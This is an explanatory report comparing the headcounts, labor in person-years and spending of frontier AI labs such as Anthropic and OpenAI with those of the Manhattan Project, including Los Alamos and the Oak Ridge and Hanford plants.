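# Staff and budgets of frontier AI labs compared with nuclear weapons programs

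## The comparison and the terms it needs

The Manhattan Project was the United States' program to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. Its workforce peaked in June 1944, when 125,310 people were working on it. Anthropic, a company that builds some of the world's strongest artificial intelligence (AI) models, had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. The Manhattan Project's peak workforce was roughly 24 times as large.

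Both numbers come from decent records. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) takes the first from a once-secret postwar report on the project's personnel. *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (EconoTimes, 2026) takes the second from the company's registration filing for its sale of shares to the public. Anthropic submitted that filing, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), to the US securities regulator on October 26.

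The two records count different people. Wellerstein's 1944 figure covers contractors' employees, the construction crews and plant operators whom outside firms hired to do the project's work. Anthropic's 2026 figure covers only its own employees and excludes its suppliers' workers. Applying Anthropic's rule to 1944 would exclude nearly the whole Manhattan Project workforce, including staff at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, which Wellerstein's source lists as a contractor operation.

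The company's accounts give some indication of how much is missing. EconoTimes reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $3.152 billion on personnel and $8.945 billion, nearly three times as much, on compute and infrastructure. Compute is the processing that AI chips do, bought or rented, to develop and run models. The spending on compute and infrastructure also pays for a good deal of labor by people outside the company. Anthropic's commitments for future years are far larger. In September, Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, reported on $518 billion of compute that Anthropic largely cannot cancel. A month later, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. The two sums may not cover the same contracts, but it would be odd to ignore either when judging how big the enterprise is.

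The headcount can also mislead in the opposite direction, because some of those 5,300 people have no counterpart in a weapons program. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) mentions sales representatives and staff who process contracts. The Manhattan Project had only one customer, so it had no sales force. The same study found that by August 2026, interactive AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. The records of 1944 contain nothing comparable, and it is far from obvious how to treat those hours in a count of labor.

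### What each kind of project has to produce

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material and a design that makes the material explode. Fissile material is uranium or plutonium whose atoms can split one another in a runaway chain reaction. Almost none of it occurs naturally in usable form, and less than one percent of natural uranium is the kind a bomb needs. A bomb program (a state's effort to build nuclear weapons, including producing the material) can either enrich uranium, which means increasing the share of the useful kind, or run reactors that turn ordinary uranium into plutonium and then extract the plutonium chemically. The Manhattan Project did both, enriching uranium at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and producing plutonium at Hanford in Washington State.

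Nobody sold either material in 1942, so the project had to build an industry to produce them, and most of its people worked on that. In the monthly figures that Wellerstein reproduces, building and running Oak Ridge and Hanford dominate, while Los Alamos, where the scientists designed the bombs, hardly shows on the graph. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, an online history, likens the size of the project's plant, payroll and labor force to that of the American automobile industry.

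Building an AI model requires chips, electricity, data and people who know how to train it. Developers feed the model enormous amounts of text and other data, and the chips gradually adjust billions of internal numbers to improve its output. The finished model is a file of these numbers. Training the strongest models takes many thousands of specialized chips running together for weeks or months in a data center with a very large power supply.

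A frontier lab is a company or division that trains models at or near the highest level of ability of its time. Most such labs rent much of their compute from companies that own data centers. Those companies buy chips from a designer such as Nvidia, which pays other firms to manufacture them. Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centers, so its staff numbers are hard to compare with Anthropic's.

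Compute thus plays roughly the same role in an AI project as fissile material does in a bomb program. Both are expensive industrial inputs, and without them even skilled designers can't produce anything. The big difference in 2026 is that an AI lab can buy compute from an existing industry.

The parallel no longer holds once the first product is finished. A bomb program keeps its plants running to make more weapons, because a second bomb needs about as much fissile material as the first. A lab can copy a trained model for almost nothing, but it keeps paying for compute to serve its customers, since every copy needs chips to run on. Part of Anthropic's $8.945 billion presumably went on serving customers, so not all of it was spent on building models.

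### Terms for people and money

Much of the disagreement about how AI labs compare with bomb programs comes from people using one word, such as "staff" or "cost", for different quantities. This section defines seven terms to distinguish those quantities.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | The people an organization employs directly on a given date | Anthropic's 5,300 on September 30, 2026 |
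| Workforce | Everyone working on a project on a given date, including contractors' employees | The Manhattan Project's 125,310 in June 1944 |
| Person-year | One person working for one year, a unit for adding up labor over time | Twelve laborers who each quit after a month make twelve hires but one person-year |
| Core team | The scientists and engineers who design the weapon or the model, without those who produce its inputs | The bomb designers at Los Alamos |
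| Training-run cost | The cost of the compute for one model's final training, without failed runs, research, staff or owned hardware | An invented case: 10,000 chips for 60 days at $2 per chip per hour comes to $28.8 million |
| Capital spending | Money spent on lasting assets such as factories, chips and data centers | The plants at Oak Ridge then, a data center now |
| Counting boundary | The rule that decides which suppliers' people and money count as part of a project | Whether to include the workers who made the chips that a lab rents |

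The choice among these terms matters more than any error in the numbers. For example, the number of people it took to make the atomic bomb depends on who is counted. Wellerstein estimates from the graph that Los Alamos and its associated operations had a couple of thousand staff at most, which is a fair stand-in for the core team. The whole project's workforce peaked at 125,310, and Wellerstein estimates that, because of turnover, around 485,000 people had worked on it by the end of the war. The highest figure is more than two hundred times the lowest. An accurate report could therefore describe Anthropic, with 5,300 people, as more than twice the size of the bomb's design laboratory or as a twenty-fourth the size of the bomb project at its peak.

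The counting boundary is the hardest of the seven to settle, because supply chains have no natural end. Dan Downing, a reader of Wellerstein's article, argued in the comments that the count should include guards, housekeepers, food suppliers, transport workers and equipment makers, and thought the total could then arguably reach a tenth of the American workforce. Downing gave no calculation, and the figure looks high. But the reasoning is sound up to a point, and it applies equally to AI, where a count could include the people who cook lunch for data center construction workers. Any count has to stop somewhere, and a fair comparison has to use the same boundary for AI labs and nuclear weapons programs.

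Training-run cost also needs care, because it is much smaller than the other sums in circulation. In the invented case above, the $28.8 million covers only the last successful run. It excludes the experiments the developers used to decide what to run, their salaries, and the cost of buying the chips outright. The Manhattan Project equivalent would be something like the cost of operating the plants for the weeks in which they made the material for one bomb, which leaves out most of the cost of developing the bomb.

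### Who makes the comparison, and why

The best-known official use of the analogy came on November 19, 2024, in the annual report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that Congress created to advise it. The top recommendation of 32, as MeriTalk quotes it, is that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain and would outdo the sharpest human minds at every task. The Washington Times (2024) described the goal as AI that surpasses anything China has created.

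eWeek lists two concrete measures under that heading. Congress would give the executive branch authority to sign contracts lasting several years, with money for leading AI companies along the whole supply chain. The secretary of defense would give AI projects a "DX" rating, the higher of two grades in a federal system that obliges suppliers to fill the government's priority orders ahead of others. Neither measure requires a government laboratory or an army of federal workers. What the commission took from the 1940s was public money, a single goal and first call on scarce supplies, with private contractors doing the work, as they did at Oak Ridge and Hanford. It also drew its counting boundary wide, since the money was to reach the supply chain as well as the labs.

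Executive branch officials soon took up the phrase. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in connection with a visit to Oak Ridge, now the site of a national laboratory. On November 24, 2025, President Trump signed the order that created the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy program. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), describes the effort as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" and states that the wartime program was a basis for the department and its laboratories.

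Unlike the commission's proposal, the Genesis Mission is a plan to use AI in science, with no stated aim of reaching AGI first. The Department of Energy is to combine its supercomputers, the government's scientific datasets and outside partners' resources into one platform, train models for particular sciences on it, and let AI agents test hypotheses and run parts of experiments. The order gave the energy secretary 60 days to list at least 20 national challenges, in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on at least one of them. The department's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) states the goal as doubling the productivity and impact of American science.

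The comparison is weaker on size. The order's wording is about urgency and ambition, but McKenzie (2025), in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*, reported that members of the administration were comparing the mission in scale to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program. The order contains no budget or staffing target. Seven of its clauses depend on appropriations from Congress, and the only cost it assigns outright is that of its own publication, which the Energy Department pays.

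Federal agencies then committed more than $5 billion across 278 projects in July 2026, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic alone spent more than that on compute and infrastructure in the first six months of the year. The Manhattan Project also cost far more, about $30 billion in 2012 prices by Wellerstein's rough conversion. Including spending by the mission's private partners would raise the $5 billion total, but how much depends on which of their projects would have gone ahead anyway.

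The analogy was still widely used in the autumn of 2026, and it still drew objections. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, calls the nuclear comparison "ubiquitous in government rhetoric" and argues that it is steering policy off course. The essay opens with two official examples of the Manhattan label, the commission's report and Wright's remark, but both predate that autumn. A few days after the essay appeared, the *Financial Times* columnist Adam Tooze (2026) rejected the label in a piece that ran in Arabic under a title meaning "AI is not the new Manhattan Project".

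The commission and the administration used "Manhattan Project" as a quick way to convey priority, and none of these official uses depends on a count of people. Staff and budgets matter much more to those who ask which states could build frontier AI, and whether a small company or a private group could. Gibbons notes that people working on AI governance look to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty for lessons, and to the idea of an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Whether it makes sense to borrow from nuclear governance depends partly on scale. A project that needs an industrial workforce is hard to hide and beyond the means of most groups, which might not be true of one that needs a few hundred people and rented chips.

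Some people take the 24-to-1 gap more or less at face value and conclude that frontier AI takes a much smaller organization than the bomb did. Others hold that AI is the larger project once the count includes the suppliers who make the chips, build the data centers and provide the power. A small lab can have an enormous supply chain, so part of this dispute is about what to count. More skeptical readers think size is a poor guide to capacity, because programs with very different numbers of people can develop the same capabilities.

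## The Manhattan Project's workforce and spending

The Manhattan Project went from planning to its peak workforce in about 22 months. Its contractors had hired few people by late 1942. In June 1944 they employed 125,310 people, about 0.2 percent of the American labor force. By the end of 1945, that number had fallen by more than half.

The monthly totals come from the Manhattan District, the Army engineering organization that ran the project and later wrote its own official history. The personnel volume of that history, which was Wellerstein's source, has exact figures from April 1944 on but only a chart for earlier months.

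| Month | Construction | Operations and research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1944 | 87,732 | 33,907 | 121,639 |
| June 1944 | 84,547 | 40,763 | 125,310 |
| November 1944 | 51,937 | 59,289 | 111,226 |
| May 1945 | 34,815 | 68,928 | 103,743 |
| August 1945 | 25,903 | 62,490 | 88,393 |
| December 1945 | 8,153 | 46,564 | 54,717 |
| December 1946 | 3,003 | 38,057 | 41,060 |

Construction workers made up most of the workforce in the first half of the project. Their number peaked at about 90,000 in April 1944 and fell steeply as they finished the plants, while the number of operators and researchers kept rising until the spring of 1945. From November 1944, operators and researchers outnumbered construction workers. Many builders took operating jobs when the construction work ran out.

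Nearly all the construction was at two sites. Oak Ridge had 46,600 construction workers at its peak in April 1944, and Hanford had 43,800 in June. Operations were much more concentrated at Oak Ridge, where a single company, Tennessee Eastman, employed 22,500 people in August 1945, more than a third of all the project's operators and researchers. The clearest breakdown by site is a postwar one from the end of 1946, when the main operating contractors had 32,929 employees, about 64 percent of them at Oak Ridge and 13 or 14 percent each at Hanford and Los Alamos.

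The peak of 125,310 covers employees of the construction firms and of the supply, operating and research contractors that worked for a fixed fee. It excludes soldiers and seems to exclude employees of manufacturers that sold equipment to the project at an agreed price.

### Turnover

Wellerstein's wartime total of 485,000 people is nearly four times the peak workforce because of turnover. By the end of 1946, contractors had made around 610,000 hires, and more than 560,000 of those jobs had ended. To estimate the wartime total, Wellerstein assumed that contractors replaced about 17 percent of their workers every month, a rate that roughly reproduces the known number of hires. He then subtracted everyone hired after August 1945.

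This figure probably overstates the number of distinct people. The records count hires, so a carpenter who quit one Oak Ridge contractor and joined another presumably appears twice. The District encouraged such moves. From August 1943, staff at its exit interview offices tried to persuade departing workers to return to their old jobs or take different ones on the same site. The figure can therefore be given only roughly, as around half a million.

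Turnover was highest in construction. Hanford lost 20 percent of its builders a month in the spring of 1944, and Oak Ridge lost 17 percent. Tennessee Eastman lost 6.6 percent of its operators a month in early 1945. At 20 percent a month, keeping 43,800 builders at Hanford for a year would take about 105,000 replacements. That is consistent with the National Park Service's *About Hanford*, which puts recruitment there at nearly 100,000 people between 1943 and 1945.

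Three Hanford construction workers resigned for every one fired for cause. Illness was the most common reason for resigning, and dust caused about a quarter of those illnesses. Most of the firings were for absenteeism. Robert Bubenzer, a Hanford supervisor quoted by one of Wellerstein's readers, remembered loneliness, depression and heavy drinking, and compared the place to a prison. Atomic Archive says better recreation, pay and services substantially reduced turnover as Hanford's population grew to 50,000 by the summer of 1944.

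The Manhattan Project had to recruit continuously. Hanford alone hired more than 9,000 people in one month in late 1943. When the project needed 2,500 more electricians than it could find, the War Department and the electricians' union arranged to borrow them from other employers for 90 days at a time.

Working hours were also used to attract and keep workers. In August 1943 DuPont, the chemical company in charge at Hanford, cut the working week from 58 hours to 48, against the advice of General Leslie Groves, the project's commander. Electricians and steamfitters began to leave much faster because fewer hours meant smaller paychecks. Groves ordered a 54-hour week in September, and turnover fell again. Strikes were a much smaller problem, with about a tenth of one percent of potential construction time lost to them.

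### Labor in person-years

The monthly workforce totals allow a rough estimate, in person-years, of how much labor the bomb took. Neither the peak nor the number of people ever hired measures this.

The 17 monthly totals from April 1944 to August 1945 add up to 1,871,814 person-months, or about 156,000 person-years. The estimate for earlier months assumes that the workforce grew linearly from zero at the start of 1943 to 121,639 in April 1944. That gives an average of about 60,800 over those 15 months, which comes to 912,000 person-months, or 76,000 person-years. The total through August 1945 is therefore about 232,000 person-years.

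The straight line is the least reliable part of the estimate. Starting it in August 1942, when the Army set up the District, would raise the total to about 257,000 but would almost certainly overstate the 1942 workforce.

Spending figures provide another check on the labor estimate. In a comment on Wellerstein's article, the historian Stan Norris posted monthly figures from *The New World*, the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson. The project spent $546 million before April 1944 and $1,208 million in the next 17 months. If a dollar bought the same amount of labor in both periods, the project used about 70,000 person-years before April 1944 and about 226,000 in total. About 230,000 person-years seems a fair estimate.

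If so, the average person stayed just under six months. Builders probably did more than half of the work, since they supplied most of the labor before April 1944 and nearly half of it afterward.

### Where the money went

Monthly spending peaked at $111 million in August 1944, two months after employment did. Total spending reached $1.75 billion by the end of August 1945 and $2.19 billion by the end of 1946, in the dollars of the time. Different methods of converting those sums into today's money give very different answers.

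Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, a companion to *Atomic Audit* (Stephen Schwartz, ed., 1998), breaks down costs by site through the end of 1945, using numbers from Hewlett and Anderson's history. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) uses the same history to separate spending on plant from spending on operations.

| Site or item | Cost through 1945 ($ million) | Share of total | Part spent on plant |
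|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, total | 1,188.4 | 63% | 74% |
| K-25 gaseous diffusion plant | 512.2 | 27% | 89% |
| Y-12 electromagnetic plant | 477.6 | 25% | 63% |
| Oak Ridge headquarters and central utilities | 156.0 | 8% | 65% |
| Clinton Laboratories | 26.9 | 1% | 44% |
| S-50 thermal diffusion plant | 15.7 | 1% | 68% |
| Hanford | 390.1 | 21% | 87% |
| Special operating materials | 103.4 | 5% | 20% |
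| Los Alamos | 74.1 | 4% | 50% |
| Research and development | 69.7 | 4% | 91% |
| Government overhead | 37.3 | 2% | 61% |
| Heavy water plants | 26.8 | 1% | 59% |
| Total | 1,889.6 | 100% | 73% |

The five rows below the Oak Ridge total are included in it. Oak Ridge and Hanford together accounted for 84 percent of spending, and Los Alamos accounted for 4 percent.

The last column is less reliable than the others. Hewlett and Anderson did not define "plant" and "operations", and Wellerstein guesses that "plant" means construction and other one-off purchases and "operations" means daily running costs. It is odd that 91 percent of research and development spending is classed as plant. But the overall pattern fits the purpose of the two big sites, and nearly three-quarters of the money went on building things.

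Most of the Manhattan Project's wartime spending bought factories that went on making material for later weapons, so any average cost per bomb is misleading. Brookings divides the wartime total by the four bombs and test devices the project produced and gets $5 billion each in 1996 prices.

Equipment and materials also explain why spending per worker was well above a worker's pay. Wartime spending averaged about $7,600 per person-year. A common laborer at Hanford earned $1.00 to $1.10 an hour in July 1945, or under $3,000 for fifty 54-hour weeks. Skilled craftsmen there could earn nearly twice as much per hour, so wages were a large part of the total.

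### The contractors and the Army

The federal government owned the main plants, but private companies and universities employed almost everyone who built and ran them. DuPont built and operated Hanford, which had three reactors and three chemical separation plants. At Oak Ridge, a subsidiary of Union Carbide ran K-25, and Tennessee Eastman, part of the Eastman Kodak photography company, ran Y-12. The engineering firm Stone and Webster was the main builder of Y-12. It had 1,062 office workers at Oak Ridge in July 1944, when they held a union election.

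Dozens of other firms had smaller roles. One ran the buses, and another, Roane-Anderson, managed the town of Oak Ridge and still had 2,948 employees at the end of 1946.

The big firms supplied experienced people as well as know-how. DuPont moved managers and technical staff to Hanford from its other businesses. Tennessee Eastman drew on its factory in Kingsport, Tennessee, and on Kodak's plants in Rochester, New York. Other companies at Oak Ridge largely copied Tennessee Eastman's existing pay scale. The Army could not have hired and trained comparable staffs from scratch in the time available.

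The government used cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts for most of this work. It reimbursed the contractor's expenses and added a fee that stayed the same however much the work cost. Nobody could sensibly quote a price for a kind of plant that had never been built, so the government took on the risk of overruns. It similarly covered university laboratories' costs, plus an allowance for overhead. Suppliers of more ordinary goods and services could work for a lump sum or a price per unit.

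Contractors were guaranteed reimbursement and so had little reason to hold down wages, so the District supervised pay. Fixed-fee contractors needed War Department approval for their wage schedules, and any salary above $9,000 a year needed authorization from Groves and the under secretary of war. The District also reimbursed the cost of recruiting workers and bringing them to the sites. The companies were the legal employers, but the Army had a say in most decisions about who worked there and on what terms.

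The District exercised that control with a small staff. It started in August 1942 with authority for 62 officers, and the limit never rose above 699. Enlisted strength, including women, peaked at just under 5,000 in November 1945. Together, these postwar maximums equal less than 5 percent of the contractors' peak workforce.

Many of the Manhattan District's soldiers worked in contractors' plants and laboratories. By the time of the Hiroshima bombing, the District had individually selected more than 3,500 soldiers for their scientific or technical skills. The Navy also lent it more than 140 officers, mainly because Tennessee Eastman could not find enough civilian engineers for Y-12.

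### The size of Los Alamos

Los Alamos is the part of the project that most resembles a frontier lab, so its size matters here even though it accounted for only 4 percent of the budget. The University of California ran it under contract. Wellerstein's estimate of at most a couple of thousand people comes from the chart of contractor employment, which omits the many soldiers at Los Alamos.

Technically trained enlisted men began arriving at Los Alamos in October 1943, and about 1,800 were working in the laboratory by August 1945. In November 1945 the military staff numbered 2,261, made up of 108 officers, 1,917 enlisted men and 236 enlisted women. Including the military staff roughly doubles the size of Los Alamos at the end of the war, to perhaps 4,000 people, which is much closer to Anthropic's 5,300 than the civilian figure is. Some of the soldiers must have been guards and clerks, so the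 core team was smaller than 4,000, but it was probably larger than the civilian figure alone implies.

By the end of 1946 the university employed 1,464 civilians at the Los Alamos laboratory. The Zia Company, which handled construction and maintenance for the remote laboratory and its town, employed 3,046, about twice as many.

### Electricity

A popular claim is that Oak Ridge used one-seventh of all the electricity generated in the United States. It comes from the 1987 autobiography of Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer who headed the Manhattan District under Groves. The claim still appears on a sign at the site, whose text is in the National Park Service's *Oak Ridge Wayside*.

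The claim is wrong by a factor of about 16. *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, by the physicist Cameron Reed, compares Oak Ridge's electricity use with national statistics. Oak Ridge used about 200 million kilowatt-hours in August 1945, its wartime peak. The country generated about 22.7 billion kilowatt-hours in an average month, so Oak Ridge's share was about 0.9 percent.

The power lines' capacity also rules out the higher figure. One-seventh of national generation would have meant a steady draw of about 4,400 megawatts, but the lines into Oak Ridge could deliver only 310 megawatts. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal utility that supplied the site, had only 2,507 megawatts of generating capacity. Reed suspects that Nichols had this utility in mind, since 310 megawatts is about one-eighth of its capacity.

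Oak Ridge used nearly 1 percent of the country's wartime electricity, a remarkable amount for one site. Most of it went to Y-12, where machines separated uranium with powerful electromagnets. They consumed just over 1.6 billion kilowatt-hours between November 1943 and July 1945, which Reed calculates was about 100 times the energy released by the Hiroshima bomb. Including Hanford and the other sites would raise the project's share of national power somewhat above 0.9 percent, but nowhere near one-seventh.

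### Why the project was so large

The project needed much of its workforce because it had to build an industry from scratch. It required uranium, highly purified graphite and fluorine in unusual quantities, and these special materials cost $103 million, more than Los Alamos did.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that the bomb could not have been built without the scientists, but that they could not have built it alone. Wellerstein similarly argues that although German physicists were behind on some points, the more important difference was that Germany's program never reached industrial production.

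The Manhattan Project built its sites on empty land for secrecy and safety, so it also had to build towns for tens of thousands of workers. According to the Nuclear Museum, planners expected about 30,000 people in the town of Oak Ridge, but it had 75,000 by 1945. Headquarters and central utilities at Oak Ridge cost $156 million, more than twice as much as Los Alamos.

In 1942 nobody knew which method of making fissile material would work, so the Army paid for several competing methods at once. K-25 pumped uranium gas through barriers with microscopic holes, which the lighter, fissile atoms pass through slightly faster. Y-12 sent charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the paths of the lighter ones more sharply. S-50 relied on lighter atoms drifting toward the hot side of a heated liquid. Hanford made plutonium instead. The heavy water plants were a backup in case graphite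 failed to work in Hanford's reactors. Graphite worked, so the project made little use of the heavy water during the war.

The three uranium plants cost $1,005 million, or 53 percent of all spending through 1945. Without them, a program that relied on plutonium alone would have cost about $884 million, and less if Oak Ridge's shared utilities had shrunk too. Such a program could still have produced the bomb tested in New Mexico in July 1945 and the one dropped on Nagasaki, since both used plutonium.

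This calculation relies on hindsight, since a planner in 1942 who chose only one method might have picked the wrong one. The three uranium plants also weren't pure duplicates, because operators eventually fed partly enriched uranium from one into another. Still, roughly half the money went to a second kind of fissile material and several ways to make it, so the Manhattan Project's actual cost is a poor estimate of the minimum cost of a first bomb.

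The United States accepted that expense for the sake of speed. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) notes that the Allies feared a German bomb until an intelligence mission in 1944 showed how little progress the Germans had made. Work at the Oak Ridge site had already begun when President Roosevelt authorized the project on December 28, 1942, according to Atomic Archive.

Groves still put speed ahead of economy in the last weeks of the war. After the July 1945 test, Oppenheimer suggested taking the enriched uranium out of the bomb meant for Hiroshima and using it to make several bombs of a more efficient design. Groves refused because it would have caused a delay.

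## The view that frontier AI takes a much smaller organization

The simplest reading of the 24-to-1 gap is that a frontier lab can stay small because it can rent what the Manhattan Project had to build. On this reading, a few thousand specialists with enough money can build the strongest AI models without recruiting and housing a city-sized workforce.

Lab executives have said something similar about their own companies. In November 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained why the company had slowed its hiring after growing from about 300 people to 950 in less than a year. "Talent density beats talent mass," Amodei said, as quoted by Contrary Research, an investors' research site. Anthropic had focused on hiring senior people from top companies and theoretical physicists who learned fast. Amodei was talking about management, but the small-organization view depends on the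 same idea. If a few very good people matter more than a lot of adequate ones, a lab gains little from mass hiring, whereas Hanford could not have been built without it.

Anthropic's staff has since grown more than fivefold.

### Headcounts since 2022

The sources for these companies' headcounts vary a lot in quality. The best figures are Anthropic's own, from its registration filing, which was used by both EconoTimes and Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Figures for the early years come from press reports, mainly by the technology news site The Information. OpenAI's latest figure comes from two unnamed people who spoke to the *Financial Times*, and Fortune (2026) repeated it.

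| Company | Date | Headcount | Kind of evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | February 2023 | 375 | Press report | The Information |
| OpenAI | Late 2023 | 770 | Press report | The Information |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | About 4,500 | Press report, unnamed insiders | Fortune |
| OpenAI | End of 2026 (plan) | About 8,000 | Press report, unnamed insiders | Fortune |
| Anthropic | 2022 | About 190 | Estimate, worked back from a growth rate | Contrary Research |
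| Anthropic | Start of 2023 | 85 | Press report | The Information |
| Anthropic | Late 2023 | 300 | Press report | The Information |
| Anthropic | End of 2024 | About 940 | Company filing | EconoTimes |
| Anthropic | September 30, 2026 | About 5,300 | Company filing | Nolan |

The two earliest figures for Anthropic can't both be right, unless the company shrank by half just before its fastest growth. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that market research firms often give higher headcounts than press reports do. It could not explain the difference, because the firms don't publish their methods, but it noted that OpenAI researcher Noam Brown had cautioned against the higher numbers for his company. The lower figure for Anthropic is probably more accurate.

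Staff at the other three large American and British labs are harder to count because each lab belongs to a bigger company. *New AI Companies Data Hub*, from the research group Epoch AI, placed OpenAI and Anthropic well behind Google DeepMind in staff numbers in 2025, but both have grown so quickly since then that the order may have changed. Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, in October 2025, leaving just under 3,000 people, according to CNBC. SpaceX, a rocket and satellite company, bought xAI in February 2026.

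A division's headcount also isn't directly comparable to a whole company's. Epoch AI points out that many OpenAI employees do support work, while the people who do the same jobs for Google DeepMind may be employed elsewhere in Google. Some of Google's AI work happens outside Google DeepMind too. Companies also differ in what they outsource. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found 27 openings at xAI for people who produce and label training data, but no dedicated openings of this kind at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Labs that need such work mostly buy it from other companies. Epoch AI tries to exclude part-time data contractors from its counts, so two labs that use the same amount of labeling could have quite different headcounts.

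None of these problems brings any lab near 125,000. Even OpenAI's planned 8,000 is about 6 percent of the Manhattan Project's peak workforce.

### How many people work on the models

Many of the people in the table sell software. When Denain and Hutcheson reviewed job openings at Anthropic and OpenAI in early March 2026, sales and related work was the largest category at both, with 31 and 28 percent of openings respectively. A year earlier the shares had been 17 and 18 percent. Research made up 12 percent of openings at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI.

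Those percentages describe jobs the companies wanted to fill, and one posting can lead to ten hires or none, but they can still give a sense of proportion. Denain and Hutcheson put OpenAI's 21 openings in chip development at 3 percent of its listings, which implies about 700 listings in all. Roughly 50 were in research. Another 43 were for its own chips, a consumer device and robots, none of which a company needs to train a language model.

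Figures for existing staff are better evidence, and Anthropic has published some. In a Ukrainian article (translated title "Anthropic hires experienced staff and avoids the young"), Dmytro Sizov (2026) reports from the company's employment study that technical teams' share of staff fell from 61 to 56 percent. Of 5,300 employees, 56 percent is about 3,000. If the 61 percent dates from around the start of 2025, technical staff then numbered about 570.

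Researchers are hard to separate from the rest of the 3,000. Anthropic tells job applicants on its page *Shape how AI meets the world* that its engineers do a lot of research, its researchers do a lot of engineering, and engineers are authors on all its papers. A count of the core team should therefore include many engineers but exclude those who work on billing systems or customers' apps, and Anthropic has not said how many do.

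Contributor lists are a second way to estimate the size of the core team. Some labs end a model's technical report with a list of everyone who worked on the model. OpenAI's report on GPT-4, the strongest public model when it came out in March 2023, credits about 280 people, which is about three-quarters of the 375 people OpenAI employed the month before. The report lists about 20 of them as core contributors to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from bulk text.

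Later lists are much longer. Meta named more than 500 people in its 2024 paper on Llama 3, and Google named more than 3,000 in its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5. Each company has its own rule for who gets on the list, so a more than tenfold increase in names over two years does not show that the work grew as much. Meta's rule was unusually strict. Its core contributors had worked on Llama 3 for at least two-thirds of the project, and everyone else on the list for at least a fifth.

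Without such a rule, a list can make the team look larger than it was. A person who helped for two weeks counts as much as one who worked for two years, and OpenAI's list for GPT-4 includes staff who handled contracts, finance and legal questions. Lists also leave people out. They rarely include the workers who label data or the employees of the companies that built the data center and made the chips. They may also omit researchers who wrote the software for an earlier model but left before work on the new one began.

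Together, the staff figures and the lists suggest that several hundred to about 3,000 people worked on a frontier model in 2025 or 2026. In 2023 the number was at most a few hundred.

### The comparison with Los Alamos

Los Alamos had perhaps 4,000 people at the end of the war, including soldiers and support staff. Anthropic has a technical staff of about 3,000, and the Gemini 2.5 paper lists a similar number of people. The difference in size between core teams has therefore mostly disappeared.

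The view that frontier AI takes a much smaller organization than a nuclear weapons program was fair in 2023, when the 280 people on the GPT-4 list amounted to 7 percent of the staff of Los Alamos, but it is now out of date.

The same holds for labor added up over time. If Los Alamos grew steadily from nothing in April 1943 to 4,000 people in August 1945, it would have used about 4,700 person-years. Anthropic's headcounts since the start of 2023 imply between 5,000 and 6,300 person-years for the whole company, depending on how one estimates headcount between the known dates. Its technical teams supplied 56 to 61 percent of that, or roughly 3,000 to 3,700 person-years. Anthropic built a series of models in that time, along with the products that use them, so any single model took less.

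The Manhattan Project used about 230,000 person-years of labor, some 40 times as many as Anthropic, which is a larger gap than the headcounts suggest. Los Alamos, which designed the bomb, was about 3 percent of the size of the project's peak workforce. Frontier AI doesn't take far fewer designers than the bomb did, but a frontier lab has no equivalent of the other 97 percent. The small-organization view therefore depends on why a lab can do without those workers and whether that will last.

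### Why a lab can do without the other 97 percent

The main reason is that AI labs can buy or rent their inputs, whereas no one in 1943 could have rented a working enrichment plant from a rival. Anthropic rents computing capacity at Colossus, a data center in Tennessee that belongs to SpaceX, which also owns xAI and so competes directly with Anthropic. According to Rolfes (2026) in *Anthropic*, an analyst's note for the data company PitchBook, SpaceX's registration filing lists the price as $1.25 billion a month for more than 220,000 chips. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which pieced together the company's finances before Anthropic's filing became public, describes this as Anthropic's largest known contract.

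Buying on this scale takes only a small staff. Denain and Hutcheson found that Anthropic was seeking engineers to direct the outside firms that design its data centers and their cooling systems, and had three openings for lawyers to negotiate data center contracts. It had no openings in chip design. The Manhattan District also had a small staff and worked through contractors, but it had to help them recruit workers and supervise the workers' pay. Anthropic's suppliers already had factories and other customers. Whether to count the suppliers' workers is a separate dispute.

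A lab's product is also software. Engineers who find a mistake in a training run can restart from a saved copy of the model. They lose time and expensive compute, but they don't have to rebuild a plant. Running a finished model also takes far fewer people than the 22,500 Tennessee Eastman employed at Oak Ridge.

Because copies of a model cost so little, sales can grow much faster than staff. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times that of a year earlier. Its staff about tripled over roughly the same period, according to Wallstreetcn (2026), a Chinese financial news site that summarized the company's employment study. Serving new customers mostly requires more chips, whereas making 14 times as many bombs would have required far more plants and operators.

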